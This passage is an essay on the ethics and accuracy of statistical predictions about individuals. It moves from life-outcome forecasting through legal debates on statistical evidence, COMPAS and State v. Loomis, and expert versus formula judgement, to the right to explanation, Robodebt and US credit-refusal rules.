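To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide prediction error into *learning error*, which comes from failing to find the best prediction for people with the same recorded data, and *irreducible error*, which comes from differences between those people. If two children with identical records end up with grade averages of 3.5 and 2.5, the best single prediction is 3.0, which is wrong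 by half a point for both, and no algorithm can do better without more information.

One boy, called Charles by the researchers, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but that term he had moved to the basement and often played video games. Another child, Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died. These things happened after the last data used for the predictions were collected, so no survey at age nine could have recorded them.

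### Whether later methods do better

The teams in the Challenge worked in 2017, and methods have improved since. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied the same families again, prepared the data more carefully, and trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03. For the median outcome, the winning method beat a single-variable model by only 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as a teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The researchers used standard methods, however, and did not test newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many kinds of tables.

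The Dutch competition did include newer methods and had far more data. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer, the type of neural network that language models are built on, were trained on the records of about four million people. Sivak and colleagues scored entries by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect score is 1. Both newer models scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method that combines many decision trees. Models based on a much smaller survey reached 0.76, but a simple model using only people's answers about whether and when they wanted children scored 0.64.

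Results from Germany are more favourable. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) turned the life histories of about 65,000 people into text and trained a language model on them. The model predicted the type of a person's next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It predicted both the type of event and the person's age at the event correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. That is a large improvement, although some events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service after its start. The model was still wrong about the event or the age in nearly two cases out of three.

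Newer methods therefore do better on some tasks, and today's results may not be the limit. Allowing for chance in conception and pregnancy, Sivak and colleagues estimated that a perfect model using the survey could have scored between 0.86 and 0.94, well above 0.76. But a bank can't rely on accuracy that nobody has achieved. Salganik and colleagues sensibly advise anyone considering a complex model to check first whether it is accurate enough for the purpose and whether it beats a simple model or an expert.

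### Learning about one person from others

Defenders of algorithms can reply that every judgement about a person rests on experience of other people. A loan officer who thinks an applicant looks dependable is relying on earlier applicants who seemed similar, just as a doctor who recognises a disease is relying on earlier patients. The officer has a reference class too, but may not be able to say what it is, and has probably never counted how often people in it repaid. Dawid notes that professionals are often very confident in such detailed personal judgements, which can be far from accurate.

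This reply shows that a bank can't avoid the problem by using people instead of models, but not that all uses of population figures are equally good. A bank deciding how much money to set aside for bad loans needs only the default rate for all its borrowers, because mistakes about individuals largely cancel out. An airline passenger can also rely on a general figure, because the passenger's age, job and health don't affect whether the aircraft crashes.

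A patient's traits affect how well a drug works, but if she and her doctor don't know which traits matter, the average result is the best guide to her chance of recovering. They can also watch how she responds and often stop the drug if it doesn't suit her. A loan applicant is in a weaker position, because the bank won't see its mistake if it wrongly refuses her. She may also know something important that the model doesn't include.

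The consequences of a mistake also matter. A school could reasonably use a weak prediction of low grades to offer children extra lessons, because a child who didn't need them would lose only a little time. Using the same prediction to keep children out of an advanced class would be much harder to defend, because someone like Charles, whose grades soon recovered, might lose a place he was well suited to.

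### Whether understanding narrows the gap

Understanding mechanisms can help with the reference class problem by showing which traits matter, such as kidney health in a patient taking lithium. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that knowing how a treatment causes harm also helps. A cancer drug may improve survival by attacking the tumour while its side effects harm some patients, and doctors who can separate these effects know better whom to watch closely.

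But the gap usually remains. The HIV drug abacavir causes a dangerous immune reaction in some patients. In 2002 researchers found from statistics that the reaction was much more common in people with a particular gene variant, though they didn't work out the mechanism until about ten years later. A later trial confirmed that testing for the variant before treatment prevented these reactions. Even so, only about half of the people with the variant would have had a confirmed reaction if they had taken the drug. More generally, *N-of-1 trials* reports that genetic tailoring of drugs has so far brought less benefit than its supporters predicted, because people's responses also depend on many other characteristics and on their surroundings. Dawid and Senn think doctors could know a treatment's effect on each patient in advance only if the system were completely understood and left nothing to chance.

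Knowing how the bank's model works would show which facts it used to group the loan applicant with other people, and she could correct any that were wrong, though it would not reveal whether she will repay. Someone who knows why a person is doing badly may also be able to change the outcome. Charles's mother stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades went back up.

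## Statistical evidence and the claim to be judged as an individual

Suppose the bank had solved the reference class problem and could correctly tell the applicant that 70% of people like her default. She might still object that she has never defaulted, and that the bank is refusing her because of what other people did. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar complaint in court, where an accurate probability can still seem the wrong basis for a decision against someone.

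### The gatecrashers and the blue bus

In the best-known example, from *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. No tickets were issued, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission money. In a civil case they need only show that their claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. So it seems they should win, which Cohen considers manifestly unjust.

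If the organisers can win against this spectator, they can win against every spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though 499 people had already paid. A court that found against everyone would make 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if it found against no one, so the result that Cohen calls absurd is slightly more accurate than the alternative. Most people still object when only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid, so the narrow margin doesn't explain the objection.

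Cohen concluded that legal proof doesn't follow the ordinary mathematics of probability, in which the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. He argued that courts should instead compare the strength of the two cases, both of which can be weak.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of another standard example, in which a bus injures someone. In the first, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and a court would readily rely on her. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts would usually refuse to hold the company liable on that basis, although the chance of a mistake is 30% in both versions.

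The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case of 1945. A driver said a bus had forced her into a parked car, and her evidence against the company was that only it had a franchise to run a bus line on that street. The court held that "mathematical chances" were not enough. Enoch and Fisher (2013) point out in *Statistical Evidence: The Case for Sensitivity* that other courts have been more willing to use such evidence. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a Michigan court presumed that Hertz owned a yellow truck because it carried the Hertz logo and Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks with that logo.

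### Equal probabilities and different verdicts

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people treat these kinds of evidence differently. His participants read about Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind and is suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only that company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. In one version, an investigator compares the tyre tracks with all ten buses of each company and finds that the tracks match 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. In another, he uses a matching technique that is right 80% of the time and testifies that he believes a blue bus killed the dog.

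Participants put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 70% in both versions, but only 10% to 20% held the company liable in the first version, compared with 60% to 70% in the second. Seok and Kim (2013), two psychologists, report these figures and found a similar gap among 29 South Korean students (40% and 79%). *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes a third version, in which an official whose logbook entries were right 80% of the time had written "blue bus" shortly before the accident. Participants were again much more willing to hold the company liable.

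Wells suggested that people discount evidence that would be equally true whichever bus was responsible. If a grey bus killed the dog, the investigator who blamed a blue one was wrong, but the tracks still match 80% of the blue buses. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, doubted this explanation and found more support for a simpler one, that people hesitate to hold a defendant liable when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent. When the tracks fully matched some buses of each company, 25% of participants held the blue company liable. That rose to 47% when the tracks only partly matched one bus of each company, with an 80% match for the blue bus and 20% for the grey.

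Niedermeier and colleagues also tested a version in which a computer program stated the conclusion. In that version 54% held the company liable, compared with 60% when a person stated it and 30% when nobody did, though the estimated probabilities were all between 73% and 78%. People may therefore be more willing to act on a statistic once a machine has stated a conclusion based on it. A judge might react differently to "high risk" on a form than to the sentence "about six in ten people with these answers were arrested again", even if the two mean the same thing.

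These experiments show how people react but don't establish whether the reaction is justified. Tripp calls the effect a serious error of judgement, and *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in a Florida State University law journal, argues that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain what is wrong with a verdict based on statistics if it is just as likely to be correct as one based on other evidence.

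### Thomson's causal connection

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson offered one explanation in 1986. Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man called Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95%, but most people would be reluctant to convict Tice of murder and not just attempted murder. Thomson traces this reluctance to an argument that she finds largely persuasive:

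1. A jury that finds someone guilty doesn't merely state a belief, because it knows that others will impose a penalty as a result.
2. It is unjust to impose a penalty if the verdict would be true only by luck.
3. To avoid relying on luck, the jury needs good grounds for thinking that some fact in evidence guarantees the defendant's guilt.
4. A fact about the world can do this only if it has a suitable causal connection with the crime.
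5. The number of pellets each man fired has no such connection with whose pellet hit Summers.

Therefore, it is unjust to convict Tice of murder on the numbers alone.

A suitable connection can take several forms. If a witness saw a blue bus, the bus's colour caused what the witness saw. If the Blue Bus Company had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party might have caused the accident. A common cause also qualifies, as when the same drunk driver hits another car a few streets away. Statistics can qualify too. If an employer's workforce is far whiter than the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the makeup of the workforce and the employer's refusal to hire a particular Black applicant.

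Thomson does not claim that such evidence is more reliable. If a jury believes a witness who is 70% reliable, there is a 30% chance that it lacks the guarantee it thinks it has. In a civil case, she says, the guarantee need only be more likely than not to exist. But this makes the second premise hard to defend. The company runs the same 30% risk of paying for an accident it didn't cause, and it is not obvious why the company should care whether the mistake comes from a witness's eyesight or from the mix of buses on the road.

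### The sensitivity account

Enoch and colleagues start with a lottery. You hold a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place. You don't know that your ticket has lost, even though it almost certainly has. If you then read in a newspaper that it lost, you do know, even if there is also a one in a million chance that the newspaper misprinted the result and you won.

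They explain the difference by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, and you would have believed you had won. If you had relied only on the odds, you would still have believed it had lost. Likewise, had the bus belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have said it was blue, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

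This explains the intuition without justifying it. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system whose courts convict only when they have knowledge or sensitive evidence, or one whose courts convict fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, and it is hard to disagree.

They therefore give a separate, practical reason for courts to care about sensitivity, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. The law should give people a reason to obey it, and it does so only if obeying makes punishment less likely. Suppose a rodeo ticket costs $20 and a court makes every gatecrasher it identifies pay $100. If most of the crowd didn't pay and the court relies on the make-up of the crowd, a spectator who buys a ticket will lose $120, while one who climbs the fence will lose only $100. If the court relies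 on video, a spectator who buys a ticket will almost certainly lose only $20.

The incentive argument is weaker in the bus case. A company with 70% of the buses would still save money by driving carefully, because it would be sued for fewer accidents. The company with the other 30% would have much less reason to take care, since courts would blame its rival whenever nobody could identify the bus. Enoch and colleagues accept that where the practical reason against using statistics is missing or weak, courts should use them, even if people remain uneasy.

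### A match in a DNA database

DNA evidence depends on statistics, yet courts regularly accept it, so it is a good test of these accounts. Type Investigations' *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) describes how San Francisco police reopened the case of Diana Sylvester, who was murdered in 1972. The surviving sample was so damaged that it contained fewer than half of the usual DNA markers. A search of California's database matched it to John Puckett, a 70-year-old man with a history of sexual violence. No other physical evidence linked him to the crime. The jury heard that a random person had a one in 1.1 million chance of matching, and convicted him.

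That figure is not the probability that Puckett was innocent. If 2.2 million men could have committed the murder, about two innocent men would match by chance, in addition to the killer. On the match alone, the probability that Puckett left the sample would be about one in three. The police had searched roughly 338,000 profiles, so they had about a 26% chance of finding at least one match even if the killer's profile wasn't among them.

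A training page from the US National Institute of Justice gives the prosecution's usual answer. The database match only leads the police to a suspect, and the laboratory then compares a new sample from him directly with the one from the crime. The second test guards against a mix-up in the database but not against coincidence, because a man who matches by chance will match again on the same markers.

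With a complete modern profile, however, the chance of a coincidental match can be far below one in a billion, so probably nobody else matches except an identical twin. Thomson's account handles both cases well. The killer's DNA caused the profile in the sample, so a match is causally connected evidence that someone with that profile left it. This is evidence against a particular man if only he has the profile, but if three men have it, the sample doesn't distinguish between them.

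Sensitivity works less well as a test, because evidence can be sensitive and still leave a defendant more likely innocent than guilty. Enoch and colleagues observe that DNA evidence is sensitive, since the police would most probably not have found the defendant's DNA at the scene if he hadn't committed the crime. But the weak match against Puckett is sensitive too, because he would almost certainly not have matched if he were innocent. Courts would therefore have to require a high probability of guilt as well, which Enoch and colleagues can accept because they rank accuracy above knowledge.

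The philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different requirement, that if the evidence misled the court, the error would need explaining. If a witness wrongly says the bus was blue, we look for a reason, such as poor light. If the court relied on the 70% share and was wrong, there is nothing to explain. Smith thinks that DNA evidence from a database search also fails this test. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, objects that if it does, virtually no other evidence used at trial would pass. Giving up the intuition about the bus case seems better than accepting that result.

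### What treating someone as an individual requires

These accounts concern whether a past event happened. A risk score or a loan model predicts what a person will do, and the usual complaint is that it fails to treat the person as an individual. Philosophers disagree about what that means.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. A bank fails to do this if it looks only at an applicant's postcode when it could easily have checked her repayment record. But considering everything it can reasonably find out is enough, even if every item is useful only because of what happened to other borrowers. This account explains why people resent crude stereotypes, but not why a verdict against the spectator in the rodeo case still looks unjust when the court has used all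 the information anyone has.

Benjamin Eidelson's 2013 account of judging people as individuals has two conditions. Someone judging a person should give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her freedom to shape her own life, and judgements about her choices shouldn't imply that she is incapable of choosing for herself. A missed loan payment is usually evidence of how the applicant has lived, but her parents' debts are not. A bank could consider both and still meet Eidelson's conditions, as long as it gave reasonable weight to her own conduct and didn't assume that her parents' debts determined what she would do.

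Renée Jorgensen argued in 2022 that the right to be treated as an individual protects a fair share of the benefits and burdens of living under law. On her view, people should be able to know in advance which facts will count against them, and to avoid those facts by their own choices. It is also unfair to use unchosen traits, or the effects of injustice, as evidence that someone has broken the law. The spectator who paid did everything the law required and still couldn't avoid the lawsuit. Jorgensen's reasoning resembles the incentive argument, but it explains what is wrong from his point of view. He has a complaint even if the verdict doesn't affect anyone's behavior.

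None of the three would ban statistical prediction, so objecting to a model merely because it judges people by groups is too broad. Eidelson and Jorgensen give the applicant a better objection, which depends on what facts the model uses and how much control she had over them.

### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge said COMPAS had identified Loomis as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

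Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and partly because the score described groups, which he said denied him an individualised sentence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score does not decide the sentence, and it noted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score. But it required future reports to include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores rely on group data and can't identify specific high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin. The warnings must also state that some studies had raised questions about whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its developers designed it for decisions made after sentencing.

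The warning about groups is true but is of little help to a judge. Taken literally, it is a reason to ignore the score altogether. It also applies to a judge's own prediction, which, like a loan officer's, is based on experience with other people.

By Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, the judge treated Loomis as an individual if he weighed the score together with everything else he could reasonably learn. Eidelson's standard requires knowing what went into the score. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about the person's own offences and about such things as whether a parent has been in prison. By Jorgensen's standard, the secrecy is a problem because Loomis could not have known which facts would count against him.

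### A model with two variables

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with much simpler methods, using records of about 7,200 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge within two years in about 65% of cases. A standard statistical formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right in about 67%. About 45% of the group faced new charges, so predicting no new charges for anyone would have been right about 55% of the time. Dressel and Farid also gave short descriptions of the defendants to people they recruited online. Individually, these people were right a little over 60% of the time, and the majority answer in groups of about 20 was right 67% of the time.

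The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, although the company replied that only a few of them go into the risk score. Either way, secrecy and complexity added very little accuracy, so a court that wanted a risk score could use one that everyone understood.

But the score would still be about groups even if people understood it completely. A 19-year-old with three convictions could read the formula and check the arithmetic, and his high score would still mean only that many young people with similar records were charged again. Publishing the formula would meet part of Jorgensen's demand, because people would know what counted against them. They could also avoid convictions by obeying the law, at least if the police and courts treated them fairly, but they couldn't change their age. An interpretable model therefore makes it easier to find out whether a score relies on the wrong facts, but someone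 still has to remove those facts, which often makes the score less accurate.

### Whether human judgement is more accurate

Defenders of risk scores can reply that without them, judges will make the same predictions less accurately. The classic evidence for this comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' informal judgements with predictions from a formula. He found that the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

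In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, covering subjects such as medical diagnoses, academic results and criminal behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on how the researchers analysed the data, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that meeting someone is the best way to judge them as an individual.

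Meehl recognised that people sometimes know something a formula leaves out. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would disregard the formula. But experts tend to override formulas too often, for reasons that seem special to the case, and on average this makes the predictions worse.

In 2023 the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendations about releasing people before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges seem to recognise real exceptions.

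In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a pretrial risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2024 that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the score alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different algorithms and different judges. Dane County's score was a simple checklist. A court can't assume that its score is a good one. Both teams also had to estimate what defendants would have done if the judges had decided differently.

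Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some nonviolent offenders. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because they consider them less to blame, though this leniency looks like an error if the purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. Age was also one of the two variables Dressel and Farid needed, so being young raises a man's risk score even though it lowers the punishment he deserves.

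The evidence on accuracy is therefore a good argument against having judges predict reoffending by intuition, but not against the view that no prediction, whatever its source, should add years to a sentence.

### Why punishment differs from prescribing

Few people feel wronged when a doctor prescribes based on group figures. If 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a bacterial infection, and the antibiotic is safe, a doctor may reasonably prescribe it at once. Enoch and colleagues discuss diagnosis as a possible counterexample to their view, and reply that the doctor still doesn't *know* that the patient has the infection. That is true, but it hardly matters to the patient, who wants the treatment most likely to make her well.

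The doctor acts for the patient's benefit and usually with her consent. If the patient turns out to be one of the 30% without an infection, she took a useless drug in return for a good chance of a cure. A man who spends two extra years in prison because 70% of people like him reoffend gets nothing in return. His imprisonment makes other people safer, and if he is one of the 30% who would not have reoffended, he serves those years without having posed the danger.

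Punishment also blames someone for what he did, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug accuses nobody. A court that convicts Tice of murder declares that he killed Summers, and that declaration is false if Simonson's pellet was the fatal one, whatever the odds were. The philosopher Lewis Ross thinks that criminal proof has a different justification from civil proof, one that requires courts to interpret it especially strictly. This would explain why statistical evidence seems less adequate against Tice, at 95%, than against a bus company that would only have to pay compensation.

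The incentive argument also doesn't apply in medicine, because bacteria don't behave differently according to how doctors prescribe. It is strongest where people can choose whether to do what the court or the bank is trying to predict or punish.

Health officials may quarantine a traveller who has probably caught a dangerous disease, mainly to protect other people and without the traveller's consent. Many people accept this if the confinement is short and comfortable, but would not accept a criminal conviction based on the same probability. So a burden imposed on statistical grounds for other people's benefit isn't always unjust, but it is much harder to justify when it is long or carries blame.

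A loan applicant's claim to be judged on her own conduct is stronger than that of a patient being prescribed a drug, but weaker than Loomis's. The bank acts in its own interest, and a refusal harms the applicant, but the bank doesn't accuse her of anything, and she may be able to borrow elsewhere. Her claim becomes stronger if every lender uses the same score, or if the bank treats a low score as proof that she is irresponsible.

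## The reasons owed to people affected by a decision

A bank and an applicant can accept the same prediction and still disagree about what should follow from it. Suppose the bank earns $500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on each default. It breaks even when the probability of repayment, p, satisfies

500p = 5,000(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 91%. If the model correctly gives the applicant an 85% chance of repaying, the bank will refuse her. Lending to 100 people like her would cost it $75,000 in defaults and earn it only $42,500. But 85 of those 100 people would have repaid, and they all go without a loan so that the bank can avoid 15 bad ones. More testing can't settle whether that is fair, because nobody disputes the model's accuracy.

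### Consent and shared aims

Passengers choose to fly, and they and the airline both want the aircraft to land safely. Patients, too, usually choose their treatment and want the same result as their doctors. For both groups, evidence that the aircraft or drug works is evidence that it will do what they want. A defendant such as Eric Loomis did not choose the risk score and does not share its purpose, so proof that it works may give him no reason to welcome it.

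An unconscious patient who arrives at a hospital after a road accident can't consent to treatment. Doctors treat her, sometimes with drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs her, because almost everyone in her condition would want to live. A shared aim can therefore make up for missing consent, but the doctors are still accountable for what they do. Since 1996, US rules have let researchers test emergency treatments on patients who can't consent, but only if the treatment might benefit those patients directly. The researchers must consult the community and announce the trial beforehand, and tell the patient or the family about it as soon as they can.

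People who live under a flight path are a harder case, because many of them didn't choose the risk and don't fly much. In October 1992 a cargo plane lost two engines and crashed into an apartment building in Amsterdam, killing 39 people on the ground. Residents have a strong claim to safe aircraft, to a say in where planes fly, and to compensation. In Britain, an aircraft's owner has to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody can prove negligence. But a resident doesn't seem to have a claim to a personal explanation. Nobody sent the planes over her house because of something they found out about her, so she wouldn't need an explanation to correct a mistake about herself or change her conduct.

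The loan applicant chose to apply, and she shares part of the bank's aim, since a loan she couldn't repay would harm her too. But their aims conflict if she has an 85% chance of repaying. Her consent is also weak. If every lender uses similar scores, she can avoid them only by not borrowing, and applying for a loan doesn't mean agreeing to any method the bank likes, especially a secret one.

People have a stronger claim to reasons when they didn't consent to a decision or when the decision-maker's aims conflict with theirs. But these conditions can't be the whole basis for the claim. If they were, residents under a flight path would have one of the best claims to a personal explanation. The applicant's case is different because the bank judges her on facts about her. She may be able to correct some of those facts and change others, but only if she knows which ones affect the decision.

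### Informed self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people in this position have a right to be told the reasons. She follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what powerful people may do at their own discretion. A proposed right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

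Vredenburgh calls this interest *informed self-advocacy*. It includes being able to tell decision-makers what matters to you when they write the rules, to plan your life around those rules, and to challenge mistaken or unfair decisions. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this, because nobody tells him what he is accused of or which rules the court follows. Some schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., faced a milder version of his problem. In 2009 the city introduced a system for rating teachers that used a complex, proprietary statistical model. The city fired some teachers with low scores, and they couldn't find anyone to explain why.

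The argument applies only to institutions that give some people authority over others and that people can't reasonably avoid. Private institutions can count too, if they distribute goods that people need for a decent chance in life. A dating website probably wouldn't count, but a bank would in a society where people need credit to study or buy a home.

Vredenburgh would require decision-makers to state the relevant rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what generally leads to the result they want. They wouldn't have to give a full account of how each decision came about. A bank might say that it counts missed payments because people who have missed one are more likely to miss others, and that borrowers who keep their total debts low usually repay.

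Many people couldn't use even this much without help, so Vredenburgh also proposes giving them free expert advice. When Indiana automated its welfare system, some applicants received notices saying they had been refused for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call.

The most difficult objection Vredenburgh considers is that an explanation everyone can understand may be too simple to be true, while preparing an accurate one for each person could be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that an institution can keep its complex model and explain it with simpler rules that roughly match it. This is cheap, but it may mislead some of the people the explanation is meant to help. If the rules match the model for 95 applicants in 100, the other five could spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

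Vredenburgh partly accepts this. When the stakes are high and a system allocates harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules out methods so opaque that people can't learn how to meet the rules. Rougher explanations are acceptable for benefits that nobody is entitled to, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use those explanations. Whether an opaque loan model is permissible would then depend on whether fair access to credit is an entitlement. Vredenburgh treats it as one when discussing US law.

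### Whether audits, appeals and compensation are enough

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from a research group both are affiliated with, describes the general right as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. One could argue that it is unnecessary because other protections are possible. Auditors could check the model, an appeals body could correct its mistakes, and the bank could compensate people it had wronged.

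Audits are better than individual explanations at finding discrimination. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, and US regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. No rejected woman could have discovered this from the reasons for her own rejection, which might have been true and sensible. Researchers likewise compared thousands of patients to discover that an algorithm used health costs as a substitute for illness. Vredenburgh accepts that unfairness is hard to see in a single case, and that US discrimination law therefore requires evidence of a pattern before an employer must justify its methods.

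But somebody has to notice that something may be wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment law. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret it. Someone rejected because of a poor credit score, for instance, may not realise that the employer is using the score to judge trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful guide to it.

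This is a good argument for giving people more than raw evidence, but a regulator who audited personality tests could have protected Behm and everyone like him without explaining anything to them. Vredenburgh's free advisers would also do part of an auditor's job, because they would see many cases and could spot patterns. The two sides disagree less about discrimination than the titles of their papers suggest.

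Appeals are a weaker substitute, because an appeal works much better if the person knows what to appeal against. If the bank tells the applicant only that she may ask for a review, she could send in her payslips when the problem was a missed payment that belonged to someone with the same name. Compensation has a similar weakness, because a bank that wrongly refuses someone usually doesn't find out about the mistake.

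None of these protections helps someone who wants to know what to do before she applies. She needs to know the rules, which a bank could publish for everyone without explaining any individual decision. The case for a right to explanation is therefore strongest for general rules and for the reasons people need in order to appeal. Vredenburgh says much the same about the limits of this right. An explanation can't overturn a refusal if nobody will hear an appeal, and sometimes it would be better to give people more routes to a job or a loan than better advice about the only one.

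### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. A computer took the annual income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency. If the averaged figure was higher, the person received a letter, and anyone who couldn't show that the average was wrong could end up with a debt.

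Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the computer would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though she owes nothing. Such cases were common because, as Vredenburgh points out, many people who claim benefits have seasonal or insecure work.

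The officials who designed Robodebt could follow every step of its calculation, and could probably have done it by hand. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt therefore shows that understanding a system is not enough to justify trusting it. Testing would have helped more. If officials had compared a few hundred randomly chosen debts with people's actual payslips, they would probably have found the problem before sending out hundreds of thousands of letters.

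Explanation did help some of the people affected. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct mistakes without knowing the details of their own cases. But knowing the rule wasn't always enough, because the agency expected people to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights several years earlier, and many no longer had the payslips.

Appeals worked for individuals but didn't stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled several times that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have been public. It kept using the method for everyone else until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 the court found that the government had unlawfully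 claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Full compensation came years too late for people who had gone without money or lived with the threat of debt collectors.

Carney's rulings would have been far more useful if other recipients had known about them. The philosopher Seth Lazar's argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* fits this problem better than Vredenburgh's. Lazar holds that people who exercise governing power must do so in a way the public can know about and challenge. On that view, the government owed all Australians an explanation of Robodebt, including those who never received a letter.

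### What the law requires

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application has to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't merely report that her score was too low. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises lenders, warned that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving these reasons.

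Vredenburgh cites duties like this as evidence that giving explanations isn't too burdensome. But a lawful notice can contain much less than Vredenburgh's argument requires. A bank can lawfully give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long the applicant would have needed to be in her job, or why it thinks this matters.

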